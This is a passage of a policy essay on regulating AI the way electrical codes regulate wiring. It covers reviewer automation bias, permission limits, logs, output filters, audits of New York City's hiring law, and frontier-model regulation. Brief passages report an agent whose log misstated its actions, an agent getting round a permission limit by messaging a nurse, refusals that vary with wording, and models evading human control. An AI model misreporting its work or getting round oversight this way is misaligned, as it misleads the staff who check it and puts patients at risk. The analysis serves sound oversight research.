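Doctors also accept wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

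*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations do not reliably solve the problem and can increase trust in wrong advice. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the screen on which people check the steps of a web-browsing agent, and tested it with 12 participants. People found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

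Some evidence from clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, which suggests the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. But the comparison does not measure how many of the chatbot's wrong assessments the doctors would have caught.

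Reviewers can also reject good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Where a system is more accurate than its reviewer, requiring the reviewer's approval may add errors, so a test should also count the correct outputs that reviewers reject.

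It is unclear how closely these results match daily work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or uses artificial tasks. A third of the coding tasks contained a silent error. A nurse might see one wrong ranking in several hundred, which is probably harder to notice, but she has a real patient in front of her and more reason to check.

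Approval also takes staff time, and the amount is hard to predict from a system's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports on two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 per cent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that the quality of review can fall if requests come too often or under time pressure.

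*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests sending human reviewers only actions that are, for example, irreversible, unusual or high-impact. It also proposes that the organisation insert known errors into the stream of requests and count how many the reviewers stop under their normal workload, which is the closest equivalent to a GFCI's test button.

Such a test covers only what the AI proposes. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes between following wrong advice and failing to act because the AI gave no prompt. If an agent fails to change an order that it should have changed, the order won't appear on a nurse's approval screen. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must supervise agents while they work, because checking outputs afterwards misses errors and nobody can test every sequence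 of actions in advance.

### Permissions, logs and fallback

A limit on permissions works even if no one is paying attention. A hospital can give its triage system an account that can read the queue but not reorder it, and the database will reject any attempt to reorder it, whatever the model produces. Of the candidate safeguards, this is the most like a GFCI, because it works with any model and a tester can check it by attempting the forbidden action.

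This safeguard fails when the harmful action is permitted. An agent that is allowed to change doses can choose the wrong dose, and the database will accept it. An agent that can't change an order might also act indirectly, by sending a nurse a message telling her to change it.

Logging lets investigators find the cause of a failure and inspectors see who approved what, though it doesn't prevent the failure itself. An agent's own log can be wrong. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent ordering pizza recorded that it had added three items to the cart when the cart held only two, and the participant believed the record. For medication, the log should come from the hospital's order database, which stores the actual changes, rather than from the agent's description of its work.

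A fallback depends on the skill of the people who have to run it. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said their coding skills were "getting rusty" from leaving everything to AI. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends keeping a share of decisions for humans to make. This would keep staff in practice and give the hospital human decisions to compare with the AI's.

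### Disclosure, filters and false alarms

Disclosure is the cheapest of the six and probably the weakest where errors are dangerous. A patient who is told that a machine wrote her advice may ask for a doctor, but disclosure does not correct the advice. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) proposes relying on warnings only for lower-risk uses, such as summarising documents, and requiring human review in areas such as medical diagnosis. Even with a clear warning about the automatic checks, participants in the coding study missed most of the silent errors, though the study had no unwarned group to show how much the warning helped.

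An output filter checks what an AI produces and blocks or flags anything that looks harmful. Many filters are AI models, so they may be sensitive to wording. Stanovsky and colleagues measured this sensitivity in models' own refusals. They gave 11 language models 160 dangerous requests, each in 20 versions that differed only in things like phrasing and capital letters. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5 per cent between versions, and for one it varied by as much as 20 per cent. The models were fairly small, and another AI model did the scoring, so the figures may not carry over to the best current systems or to separate filters. But if filters are similarly sensitive, a laboratory that tested only one wording of each request could easily pass a bad filter.

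Even a filter with good test scores can be impractical to use. Suppose a hospital group's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A filter catches 95 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones.

- True alarms: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 a day
- False alarms: 0.02 × 9,990 = 199.8 a day
- Share of alarms that are false: 199.8 / (199.8 + 9.5) = 95 per cent

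Staff would face about 21 false alarms for every real one. If each alarm took three minutes, they would spend more than ten hours a day on them, and one harmful action would still get past the filter every two days. They would also come to assume that alarms are false, which is how nuisance tripping leads people to bypass a GFCI. If they recognised only 39 per cent of the real alarms, the rate in the coding study, the filter and the staff together would stop fewer than four of the ten harmful actions.

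Improving the filter to catch every harmful action would barely help, because 95 per cent of its alarms would still be false. To lower that share to 50 per cent, the filter would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless action in 1,050, instead of one in 50.

Another way is to filter fewer actions. If 500 of the 10,000 actions involve dangerous drugs, and these include eight of the ten harmful ones, filtering only those 500 would produce about 17 alarms a day, of which 56 per cent would be false. The other two harmful actions each day would go unchecked. The example supports tying the filter to a narrow deployment setting, provided the drafters know where the harm is concentrated.

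Power engineers already distinguish the two kinds of mistake. They call a circuit breaker "dependable" if it operates when it should and "secure" if it does not operate at other times (Landwehr and Valdes, 2017, *Building Code for Power System Software Security*). A product standard for AI filters would need to set a limit for each kind of mistake and state the rate of harmful actions at which to judge the filters.

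### Rules that name a device and rules that name a result

A rule can be prescriptive, specifying what to install, or performance-based, specifying what to achieve. Carl Landwehr, a computer security researcher, illustrates the difference with buildings in *Regulatory Tales* (2021). A code can require a brick or stone exterior, or it can require that the building withstand a 100-mile-an-hour wind. The wind requirement leaves the builder free to invent something better, but Landwehr points out that somebody then has to show that the building meets it.

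His example from aviation shows how much depends on the wording. When manufacturers began using computers to control aircraft in the 1970s, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first suggested that the software should be as reliable as the wings. Developers said they couldn't build to that and asked for a number. The FAA set a limit of one failure per billion flight hours and required manufacturers to show by analysis that they met it. Flight tests could not have shown this, because, as a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate of one in a billion would take three billion hours of flying without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

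The test also has to resemble real use. Volkswagen wrote engine software that recognised the conditions of the official emissions test and ran the engine cleanly only then. The deception lasted until a university researcher measured the exhaust on the road in 2014. An AI provider could tune a product to a published set of test questions without meaning to deceive anyone, and the product might then do worse on a hospital ward than on the test.

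Stanovsky and colleagues raise the more fundamental objection that engineers have no theory for predicting whether a model that refuses a request will refuse the same request in capital letters. Engineers do understand the forces in a car crash, so a car that protects its passengers at 100 kilometres an hour should also protect them at lower speeds. The objection applies much more to performance rules for the model than to rules for the systems around it, because whether a database rejects an unauthorised change does not depend on how the model interpreted the request.

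The GFCI rule combines a prescriptive code, the NEC, with a performance standard, UL 943. An AI code could do the same, but only for safeguards that have a comparable performance standard.

### An earlier building code for software

Landwehr proposed something similar for software security more than a decade ago in *We Need a Building Code For Building Code*, an essay in Communications of the ACM. He compared security specialists to firefighters in a city whose builders keep putting up new firetraps. He wanted industry experts to agree on a code first, perhaps with the support of insurers, and governments to adopt it later. To keep inspections simple, he advised leaving out any requirement that only intensive expert review could check, because there would never be enough reviewers.

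Forty people from industry, research and government met in New Orleans in November 2014 and drafted a code for medical device software, and a second group later wrote one for power systems. The codes concentrated on common programming mistakes because attackers exploited those most. One element is the use of a programming language that makes certain memory errors impossible, and an evaluator can check this by confirming which language the developer used. According to Orr's *Report outlines building code for medical device software*, the medical code also recommended restricting the software's privileges, keeping a tamper-resistant record of security events and designing the software to operate safely during an attack. These three recommendations correspond roughly to three of the six safeguards above.

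The authors were frank about the difficulties. Landwehr (2013), in *Metaphorical Cybersecurity and Building Codes*, lists five that a discussion group had identified:

1. Software changes fast, so a code may fix the wrong practices in place.
2. Software systems are larger and more complex than buildings.
3. Many properties affect security, and they interact.
4. The hardware underneath is complex too, and opaque.
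5. It is hard to divide the cost of compliance in proportion to the benefit.

The New Orleans report, *Workshop to Develop a Building Code and Research Agenda* (Landwehr, 2015), adds practical questions that the group had no time to settle, including who would evaluate a product, who would decide whether it passed, and what to do about old devices and third-party software. The draft also left out evidence that each element worked, because contributors had supplied uneven amounts of it. The group had no plans to maintain the code, so there was no equivalent of the NFPA's panels.

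*Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) later listed the "building code" among ways to govern AI and cited both drafts as examples. It describes such codes as rules that a system must satisfy before sale. The two drafts were never compulsory; they were offered to any standards body that wanted to take them up.

From the 1980s, the US government regularly tested computer products, rated their security, and encouraged its own departments to buy the better ones. It had issued 85 certificates by 2000. Landwehr's lecture attributes this disappointing result partly to slow evaluations, which had to start again when a company released a new version, and partly to customers who preferred newer features to proven security. AI products change even faster, which favours standards for parts that stay the same when the model changes, such as the approval screen or the permission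 system.

AI also lacks an equivalent of the safe programming language. A model that recommends the wrong dose may contain no programming mistake. Landwehr and Valdes warn that even ordinary software has too many possible states for testing alone to prove it correct, and they recommend mathematical proof where the program is small enough. The code that checks an agent's permissions might be small enough for such a proof.

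### Standards without a minimum

Software standards have often lacked a fixed threshold. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2024) examines the frameworks of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's Cybersecurity Framework refers organisations to a list of controls, one of which requires them to fix security flaws within "organization-defined response times". A company can say it follows this control whether it allows itself two days or two years. If UL 943 worked the same way, each GFCI manufacturer could choose its own trip current.

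NIST's January 2023 AI framework is voluntary and leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement. Choi objects to treating such documents as a legal standard of care. Ohio, for example, shields businesses from some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. If almost any practice conforms, a court learns little from a company's compliance.

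Encryption is the exception, because NIST's standards name specific algorithms and laboratories can check whether a product implements them correctly. Choi attributes this success to the narrow task, since an encryption algorithm does one mathematical job and experts can compare its strength. Even so, measurement did not guarantee honesty. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator that the National Security Agency had apparently weakened on purpose, and it withdrew its support only after leaks in 2013.

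Choi takes NIST's retreat from detailed standards as strong evidence against central, uniform rules for software. That may be right for a requirement as broad as "trustworthy" AI, but his own account of encryption suggests standardising only the safeguards with a narrow job. A permission limit and a tamper-resistant log would qualify. A reviewer's attention would not, though two hospitals could at least compare how many planted errors their reviewers catch.

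### Permission to deploy by score

Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, goes to the other extreme and proposes numbers for everything. Each deployment would receive five scores from 0 to 100, for risk (R), alignment with its intended purpose (A), effects on third parties (E), human control (C) and auditability (T). The regulator would approve it only if even the lowest score reached the threshold:

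min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ

The threshold τ depends on the jurisdiction and the domain, such as health care in the EU, and may differ between the five scores. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's margin of error must also meet the threshold. An approved deployment gets a signed digital certificate with an expiry date, and the authorities can revoke the certificate after an incident or an unapproved change.

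Suppose a triage system scores 90, 85, 80, 40 and 95, and the threshold for each score is 60. The average is 78, but the system fails because it scores only 40 for control. This is sensible, because good records do not help a nurse who cannot stop the system. The proposal also applies the test to the whole deployment, including the people involved and the actions the system can take, so the same model could pass in one hospital and fail in another.

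Saparning refers to standardised test suites but specifies none, gives no threshold values and reports no trial, so the scores have no clear meaning. He also defines risk as the expected probability and severity of harm but requires a deployment to score above a minimum, so the rule, read literally, rejects a system for being too safe. He presumably means a reversed scale, but a regulator could not adopt the formula as written.

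He also expects too much of cryptography. The certificate contains a digital fingerprint of the evidence, which would show whether anyone altered a file later but not whether an auditor had invented the results. It therefore would not expose fake audits, although the proposal says it would.

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) builds a score from more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents, sorted into 29 groups of weaknesses. The paper describes the field as having no established method for producing a consistent, reproducible score. Its own score starts from a list of failures, which cannot show how often similar systems worked without trouble. Until two laboratories can score the same deployment and get nearly the same result, a threshold of 60 only appears more precise than a requirement for "appropriate" oversight.

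### An illustrative rule for medication orders

The following rule is an illustration, and no authority has proposed it. It applies to an agent that can change hospital patients' medication orders. The main barrier is a limit on the agent's permissions, and the second is human approval.

| Part | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An AI agent in a hospital can create, change or stop a medication order. |
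| Safeguard | The agent's account may only save drafts. A draft takes effect when an authorised prescriber confirms it on a listed approval screen, which shows the old order, the new order and the patient's allergies, weight and kidney function. The order database logs both steps. Prescribers write at least one order in twenty without the agent. |
| Test | A laboratory makes 3,000 varied attempts to change an order from the agent's account, and none succeeds. Each hospital mixes 100 wrong and 100 correct test drafts into normal work. Prescribers must stop at least 95 of the wrong ones and accept at least 95 of the correct ones. The software prevents test drafts from reaching a patient. Both tests are due again whenever the model or the screen changes. |
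| Exception | If the record lists an allergy to a drug, the agent may hold the next dose for up to 15 minutes without approval. It must alert the nurse at once. |
| Expiry | The rule lapses three years after publication of the test procedure, and no later than 31 December 2031, unless its drafters renew it using data on errors stopped, correct orders rejected and delays. |

If a laboratory tries 3,000 times to get past a safeguard and fails every time, the statistical "rule of three" suggests that fewer than one in 1,000 such attempts would succeed. This estimate applies only to attempts like those the laboratory made, so it must keep adding new kinds.

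The second test is less exact. Prescribers who catch 90 per cent of errors would pass the part on wrong drafts about 6 per cent of the time, and those who catch 97 per cent would fail it about 8 per cent of the time. A larger test would distinguish the two groups better but take more of their time. Prescribers must also accept correct drafts, because otherwise they could pass by rejecting everything.

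The pass mark of 95 is a guess, and many hospitals might miss it. Even the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment were right less than half the time when given wrong suggestions. If prescribers did no better, the rule would effectively ban such agents, so its drafters should check for this in a trial before making it compulsory.

A hospital that failed the test could add a pharmacist as a second reviewer. If each reviewer independently caught 60 per cent of the errors, together they would catch 84 per cent, which is still too few. In practice they would probably catch fewer, because both would be looking at the same plausible draft.

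## Inspection, compliance and measured results

The rule for medication orders would protect patients only in hospitals that followed it. Electrical codes also depend on compliance, and authorities secure much of it by requiring electricians to apply for a permit before they start work.

### From permit to power

In most of the United States, an electrician needs a permit to wire a house. An inspector looks at the cables before plasterboard covers them, and comes back when the sockets and breakers are in place. In many areas the power company will not connect a new house until the inspector has approved it. A builder can hardly sell a house without electricity, so this condition probably does more than any fine to make builders follow the code.

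Licensing, product testing, lawsuits and insurance support the inspector's work. An electrician who keeps breaking the code can lose the licence he needs to work. A laboratory's mark on a GFCI means the inspector doesn't have to measure its trip time. If bad wiring injures a tenant, her lawyer can cite the code violation in court, and the owner's insurer may dispute the claim.

Running this system takes many people. According to the October 2025 minutes of the Minnesota Board of Electricity, officials issued 132,655 electrical permits and made 193,987 inspections in 2024 in the areas the state inspects, or about three inspections for every two permits. Roughly 30 per cent of candidates fail the state's electrician exams. Homeowners may do their own wiring if they get a permit, and they took out about 6 per cent of the permits issued in the first nine months of 2025. The state also had 134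 open investigations. Unlicensed work heads its list of allegations, ahead of code violations.

### Work that inspectors never see

Minnesota issued 137,744 permits in 2022 and later closed 9,006 of them, or 6.5 per cent, without a final approval. Some owners may have dropped their plans, and others may have finished the work without calling the inspector back. The records also leave out anyone who never applied for a permit, such as a handyman who adds a socket. Permit counts therefore don't measure what share of all wiring follows the code.

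Older homes are a larger gap, and the code allows it. A new edition applies to new work and generally does not require owners to upgrade existing installations. An owner who replaces a bathroom socket must add GFCI protection, but may otherwise keep the old socket for decades. According to ESFI, about half of American homes predate GFCIs, and 43 million may lack protection.

An installed GFCI may no longer work. A survey by the American Society of Home Inspectors, published in 1999, found that about a fifth of the GFCIs its members tested gave no protection. GFCIs of that generation could keep supplying power after their protection failed, so a resident who never pressed the test button would not have known. Product tests became tougher in 2003, so the share of GFCIs that give no protection may be lower today.

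### How far electrocutions fell

The best-known figures on results come from ESFI, a safety foundation backed by the electrical industry. The table compares them with later federal figures from *Electrocutions Associated With Consumer Products* (Hanway, Massie and Seebruck, 2023), a report by staff of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). The last column shows how far each figure is below ESFI's average for the 1970s.

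| Yearly average | 1971–1980 | 2011–2020 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All electrocutions, ESFI | 1,101 | 246 | 78% |
| All electrocutions, CPSC staff | | 275 | 75% |
| Involving consumer products, ESFI | 491 | 41 | 92% |
| Involving consumer products, CPSC staff | | 72 | 85% |

Both sets of figures are based on death certificates. The National Center for Health Statistics compiles every certificate in the country and codes the cause of death, but its files don't name the product involved. CPSC therefore obtains copies of the certificates, checks each one for mention of a product and scales the result up to the national total.

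ESFI's lower total seems to come from mixing two counts. Its yearly totals match the national records exactly from 2004 to 2009, but from 2010 they drop below those records and stay close to the number of certificates CPSC had collected, which is incomplete. The correction is modest, and the fall in deaths is still large. The population also grew by about half between the two periods, so the death rate fell by about 83 per cent even on the higher count.

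The figures for consumer products are much less reliable, because the method of counting changed. In ESFI's series, electrocutions involving consumer products fell from 180 in 2001 to 60 in 2002, while total electrocutions hardly changed. *2001 Electrocutions Associated with Consumer Products* (Chowdhury, 2004) describes the older method, which assumed that every electrocution at a home, farm or sports ground involved a product. Later reports, such as *Electrocutions Associated with Consumer Products* (Hanway and Siddiqui, 2017), count a death only if it involved a product and was not work-related. They leave out most deaths from direct contact with power lines or installed wiring. The change of definition therefore probably explains much of the fall of more than 90 per cent in ESFI's series. CPSC staff have also raised their estimates for 2011, 2012 and 2013 from 40 deaths a year to 60,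 50 and 70, while ESFI's table lists 50, 40 and 40.

### How much of the fall GFCIs explain

ESFI credits GFCIs with saving thousands of lives and says that without them, or without full adoption of the NEC, deaths "would have continued to tragically increase". The trend in deaths alone can't support that, because it doesn't show how many people would have died without GFCIs. Over the same decades, manufacturers also introduced double-insulated power tools and hair dryers with built-in shock protection, and appliance standards limited leakage current.

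Electrocutions that did not involve consumer products, such as those of factory and power-line workers, offer a rough comparison. The calculation below uses five-year averages and ends in 2001, before the definition changed. For 2001 it uses Chowdhury's total of 411 deaths, because ESFI's 441 looks like a typing error.

| Yearly average | 1971–1975 | 1997–2001 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving consumer products | 537 | 178 | 67% |
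| All other electrocutions | 600 | 280 | 53% |

If product-related deaths had fallen only as fast as the others, there would have been about 251 a year around 2000. The actual number was 73 lower. GFCIs and other household measures together might explain that difference, which is about a fifth of the total fall of 359.

The estimate could be too high, because it includes the effect of safer hair dryers as well as GFCIs, or too low, because the comparison group includes building workers, whom GFCIs also protect. Still, 70 lives a year would add up to 1,400 over two decades, so ESFI's "thousands" is not absurd.

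The age of the housing stock provides another check. ESFI lists 51.1 million "GFCI protected homes" for 2001. This appears to be a running total of homes completed since 1968, because its yearly increases match the Census Bureau's counts of newly completed homes. Those homes made up about 43 per cent of the roughly 119 million in the country. If GFCIs had prevented every product-related death in them, and all homes were otherwise equally dangerous, the death rate would have fallen by about 43 per cent, but it fell by about three-quarters. Other changes must account for much of the difference, though some owners of older homes also installed GFCIs, and ESFI's figure doesn't include those homes.

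Product-related electrocutions have risen more recently, averaging 100 a year from 2018 to 2020. Hanway and colleagues found a statistically significant upward trend over the decade, even though the NEC kept adding places that need GFCIs. The main reason seems to be fractal wood burning, a craft in which hobbyists run high voltage through damp wood to burn branching patterns into it, often with a transformer taken from a microwave oven. CPSC's certificates mention it in 54 of 166 cases from 2018 to 2020. Without the cases that mention it, the count stays between 29 and 41 in every year from 2011 to 2020. A GFCI in the wall gives little protection here because the transformer separates the high-voltage circuit from the house wiring, so the rise is not evidence that GFCIs have stopped working.

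A better study would compare similar homes with and without GFCIs, or states that adopted the same rule in different years. Both are difficult. The factors CPSC staff list for sorting cases include the victim's age, the product and the activity, but not whether the circuit had a GFCI. At 72 deaths a year nationally, the average state has between one and two, too few to reveal the effect of requiring GFCIs in one more room. The case for GFCIs therefore rests mostly on the physics, the early experiments and a national decline consistent with them. This evidence is enough to justify a cheap device in a bathroom, but it is weaker support for each later extension of the rule, where the remaining risk is smaller.

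### New York City's hiring audits

For AI, researchers have looked most closely at Local Law 144, New York City's law on bias audits and notices for hiring software, which took effect in July 2023. That autumn, for the study *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, spending up to 30 minutes on each.

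| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers email to applicants.

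The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by not posting an audit. Some may not have used such software, and others may have used it but decided that its score carried too little weight for the law to apply. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell a lawful omission from a violation, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When they and Consumer Reports wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company that used such tools elsewhere had stopped using them for jobs in the city.

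Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad audit. American federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, so publishing a ratio that low can help a rejected applicant sue. A single continuing violation of Local Law 144, at $1,500 a day, costs at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that the students found were below 0.8. Yet auditors told the same research group that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. One employer had taken down a report with two low ratios before the study began. A builder who installs a GFCI faces no comparable risk, because the device does not produce evidence against him.

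In a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found more audits but no better coverage. They spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, and the 116 they found, in 44 reports, covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. They found no public register kept by the city, and some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the team could check its data.

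Many of the audits were also incomplete because applicants had not stated their sex or race. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.84. If another 20 applicants, all rejected, were women who had not stated their sex, the true ratio would be 0.70. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing answers could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

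### How the city enforced the law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, and its page about the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites people to report employers. But an applicant who receives no notice has little reason to suspect that software ranked her. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints by the time they published.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 per cent never reached the department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one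 case of non-compliance. The state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They blamed poor procedure, noting that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The gap between one and 17 suggests that publishing an audit achieves little if the official reading it doesn't know what to look for. But publication did let a second authority repeat the check and see how much the first had missed.

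The department accepted most of the recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, more money, more staff and a research division. The law firm advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools before the department contacts them. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's plans for AI emphasise enforcing existing city laws. These changes should produce better data than the first two years did, but more staff cannot settle which tools the law covers. To settle that, the city would have to tighten the definition or make employers register every tool that scores applicants.

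Governments have had similar trouble tracking their own systems. In August 2026, the comptroller found that New York City had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 on its agencies' use of AI (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*). The city relies on those agencies to report their own tools, so the record number on its latest yearly list may reflect greater use of AI, fuller reporting, or both. Government Technology reports that an earlier audit found too little central guidance and oversight of AI at state agencies, which use it for tasks such as monitoring prisoners' phone calls.

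### Counting the harm

When an electric shock kills someone, the cause is often obvious from the scene. Death certificates have separate codes for electric current, and CPSC had about 90 per cent of the certificates for electrocutions between 2011 and 2020. Fire departments report what started the fires they attend. These records are slow and incomplete, but CPSC staff were still able to use them to notice fractal wood burning within a few years of its appearance.

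No such code exists for a wrong triage ranking. If the hospital's AI system puts a man with chest pain too far down the queue and he dies, his death certificate will list a heart attack. His family may never learn that software ranked him, and the nurse may assume he waited because the department was busy.

Public databases of AI incidents rely largely on news reports and voluntary submissions. They are useful for learning how systems fail, but they favour newsworthy events. A chatbot that insults a customer is more likely to be recorded than a hiring tool that quietly rejects qualified applicants. The databases also lack the usage figures needed to calculate a failure rate.

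Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if someone has died. Serious incidents include deaths, grave damage to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider. These reports could be much better records than newspaper stories, because the companies have the logs.

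The duty has two weaknesses. It covers only high-risk systems, so a provider that has exempted its own product need not report. It also begins only when somebody suspects that the AI contributed to the harm. A hospital could find more of these cases by looking up the AI ranking of every patient who died or got much worse while waiting, whether or not anyone had complained. It would also need the rankings of a random sample of other patients to tell whether bad rankings were more common among those who came to harm.

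### Who could inspect AI

The easiest inspectors to find are those who already visit the places where AI is used, such as health inspectors in hospitals and bank examiners in banks. They know how a triage desk or a loan department should work, and they have the power to demand records. Most of them do not know how to test software, and New York's experience suggests that a nearby technology office helps only if inspectors consult it.

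Private auditors have the technical skills but may lack access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that New York's rules don't specify how an auditor gets into the system, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. The employer usually rents the software from a vendor, and the vendor controls the training data and inner workings. A rule about the deployment setting avoids some of this problem, because an inspector can try the forbidden action from the triage system's account, or read the order database's log, without the vendor's help.

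Auditors should not depend on the goodwill of those they inspect. In New York the employer chooses and pays the auditor. In an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and re-checked some of their readings. These auditors reported far fewer false passes than those hired by factories in the usual way, and the factories then polluted less. Electrical permit fees work similarly, because the builder pays for the inspection but doesn't choose the inspector.

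AI deployments have no point at which they must wait for approval. The closest equivalent to connecting a building's power is giving a system access to live data. A health authority could require a hospital to file a short notice before its triage system first reads the real patient queue, and forbid the company that runs the patient database from granting access without a permit number. The authority would then have a list of every such system, which New York has never had for hiring tools. It could inspect all the dangerous ones and a random sample of the rest. A hospital could still evade the rule by having staff copy patients' details into an office chatbot, which would be as hard to detect as a socket installed by a handyman without a permit.

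### What insurers are doing

Fire insurers enforced the early wiring rules because they paid for fire damage. With AI, insurers' first broad response has partly been to avoid covering the harm. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. An insurer that adds an exclusion does not pay for the harm it excludes, so it has little reason to ask what safeguards a customer has.

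Others sell insurance specifically for AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched publicly in 2025, combines a standard for AI agents, independent audits against that standard, and insurance for companies that pass. This resembles the old arrangement in electricity, where insurers backed both the code and the testing laboratory. AI cover is hard to price, however. A fire insurer in 1900 could count burnt mills and compare premiums with losses, but an insurer covering the hospital's medication agent has few past claims to go on, so it must either charge for the uncertainty or cap what it will pay. As a condition of cover, it could require the hospital to share its planted-error results and order logs, which would also provide the missing loss data.

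## Where the analogy fails: general-purpose models, agents and harms that spread

An inspector or an insurer can visit a hospital that uses a medication agent. If a criminal in a rented flat uses the same underlying model to break into the hospital's computers, nobody has a reason to inspect the flat, and no sensible list of deployment settings would include it. Household current is much the same in every room, so the danger depends largely on the room, but some of the danger of a general-purpose model comes from the model itself.

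### Dangers that come with the model

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for regulating models directly. It focused on highly capable general-purpose models that could put public safety at severe risk, for example by helping a non-expert make a chemical weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks or evading human control.

"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) identifies three problems. A developer may not discover a dangerous ability until after release. Safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable. Models also spread, and people can run a downloadable one without its original safeguards. The paper proposes that developers assess risks before release, let outside experts examine the model and keep monitoring it afterwards. Governments would require registration and might license the most capable models. Several of the 24 authors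 worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which could afford a licence more easily than a start-up could. The authors meant these rules to complement others, and admitted that their definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a statute.

In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected the premise that safety is a property of the model. Their best example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link. The text may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The harm is on the linked web page, which the model has no access to, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary emails too. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as the scanners that check incoming mail.

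They allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so developers should train models to refuse to make them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses the same example: if training leaves a model able to produce such images, people could produce them wherever the model is available.

Cullen O'Keefe, one of the 2023 paper's lead authors, replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the deployment setting. That is surely right, but it doesn't settle which safeguards belong where.

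The phishing argument depends on the model having little context about the attack. An agent that finds a weakness, breaks in and copies the files has nearly the whole attack in its context, so its developer has a better chance of training it to refuse, or of spotting the attack in its logs. But a security tester working for the hospital would ask for many of the same steps, and the agent can't easily check whether the hospital hired the person giving it instructions.

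Mail scanners are also a safeguard tied to a place, and a code could require hospitals to have them. But such a code would have to cover every possible victim, including people at home, while a rule on models would need to cover only the few companies that build the most capable ones.

### The dispute over models and uses

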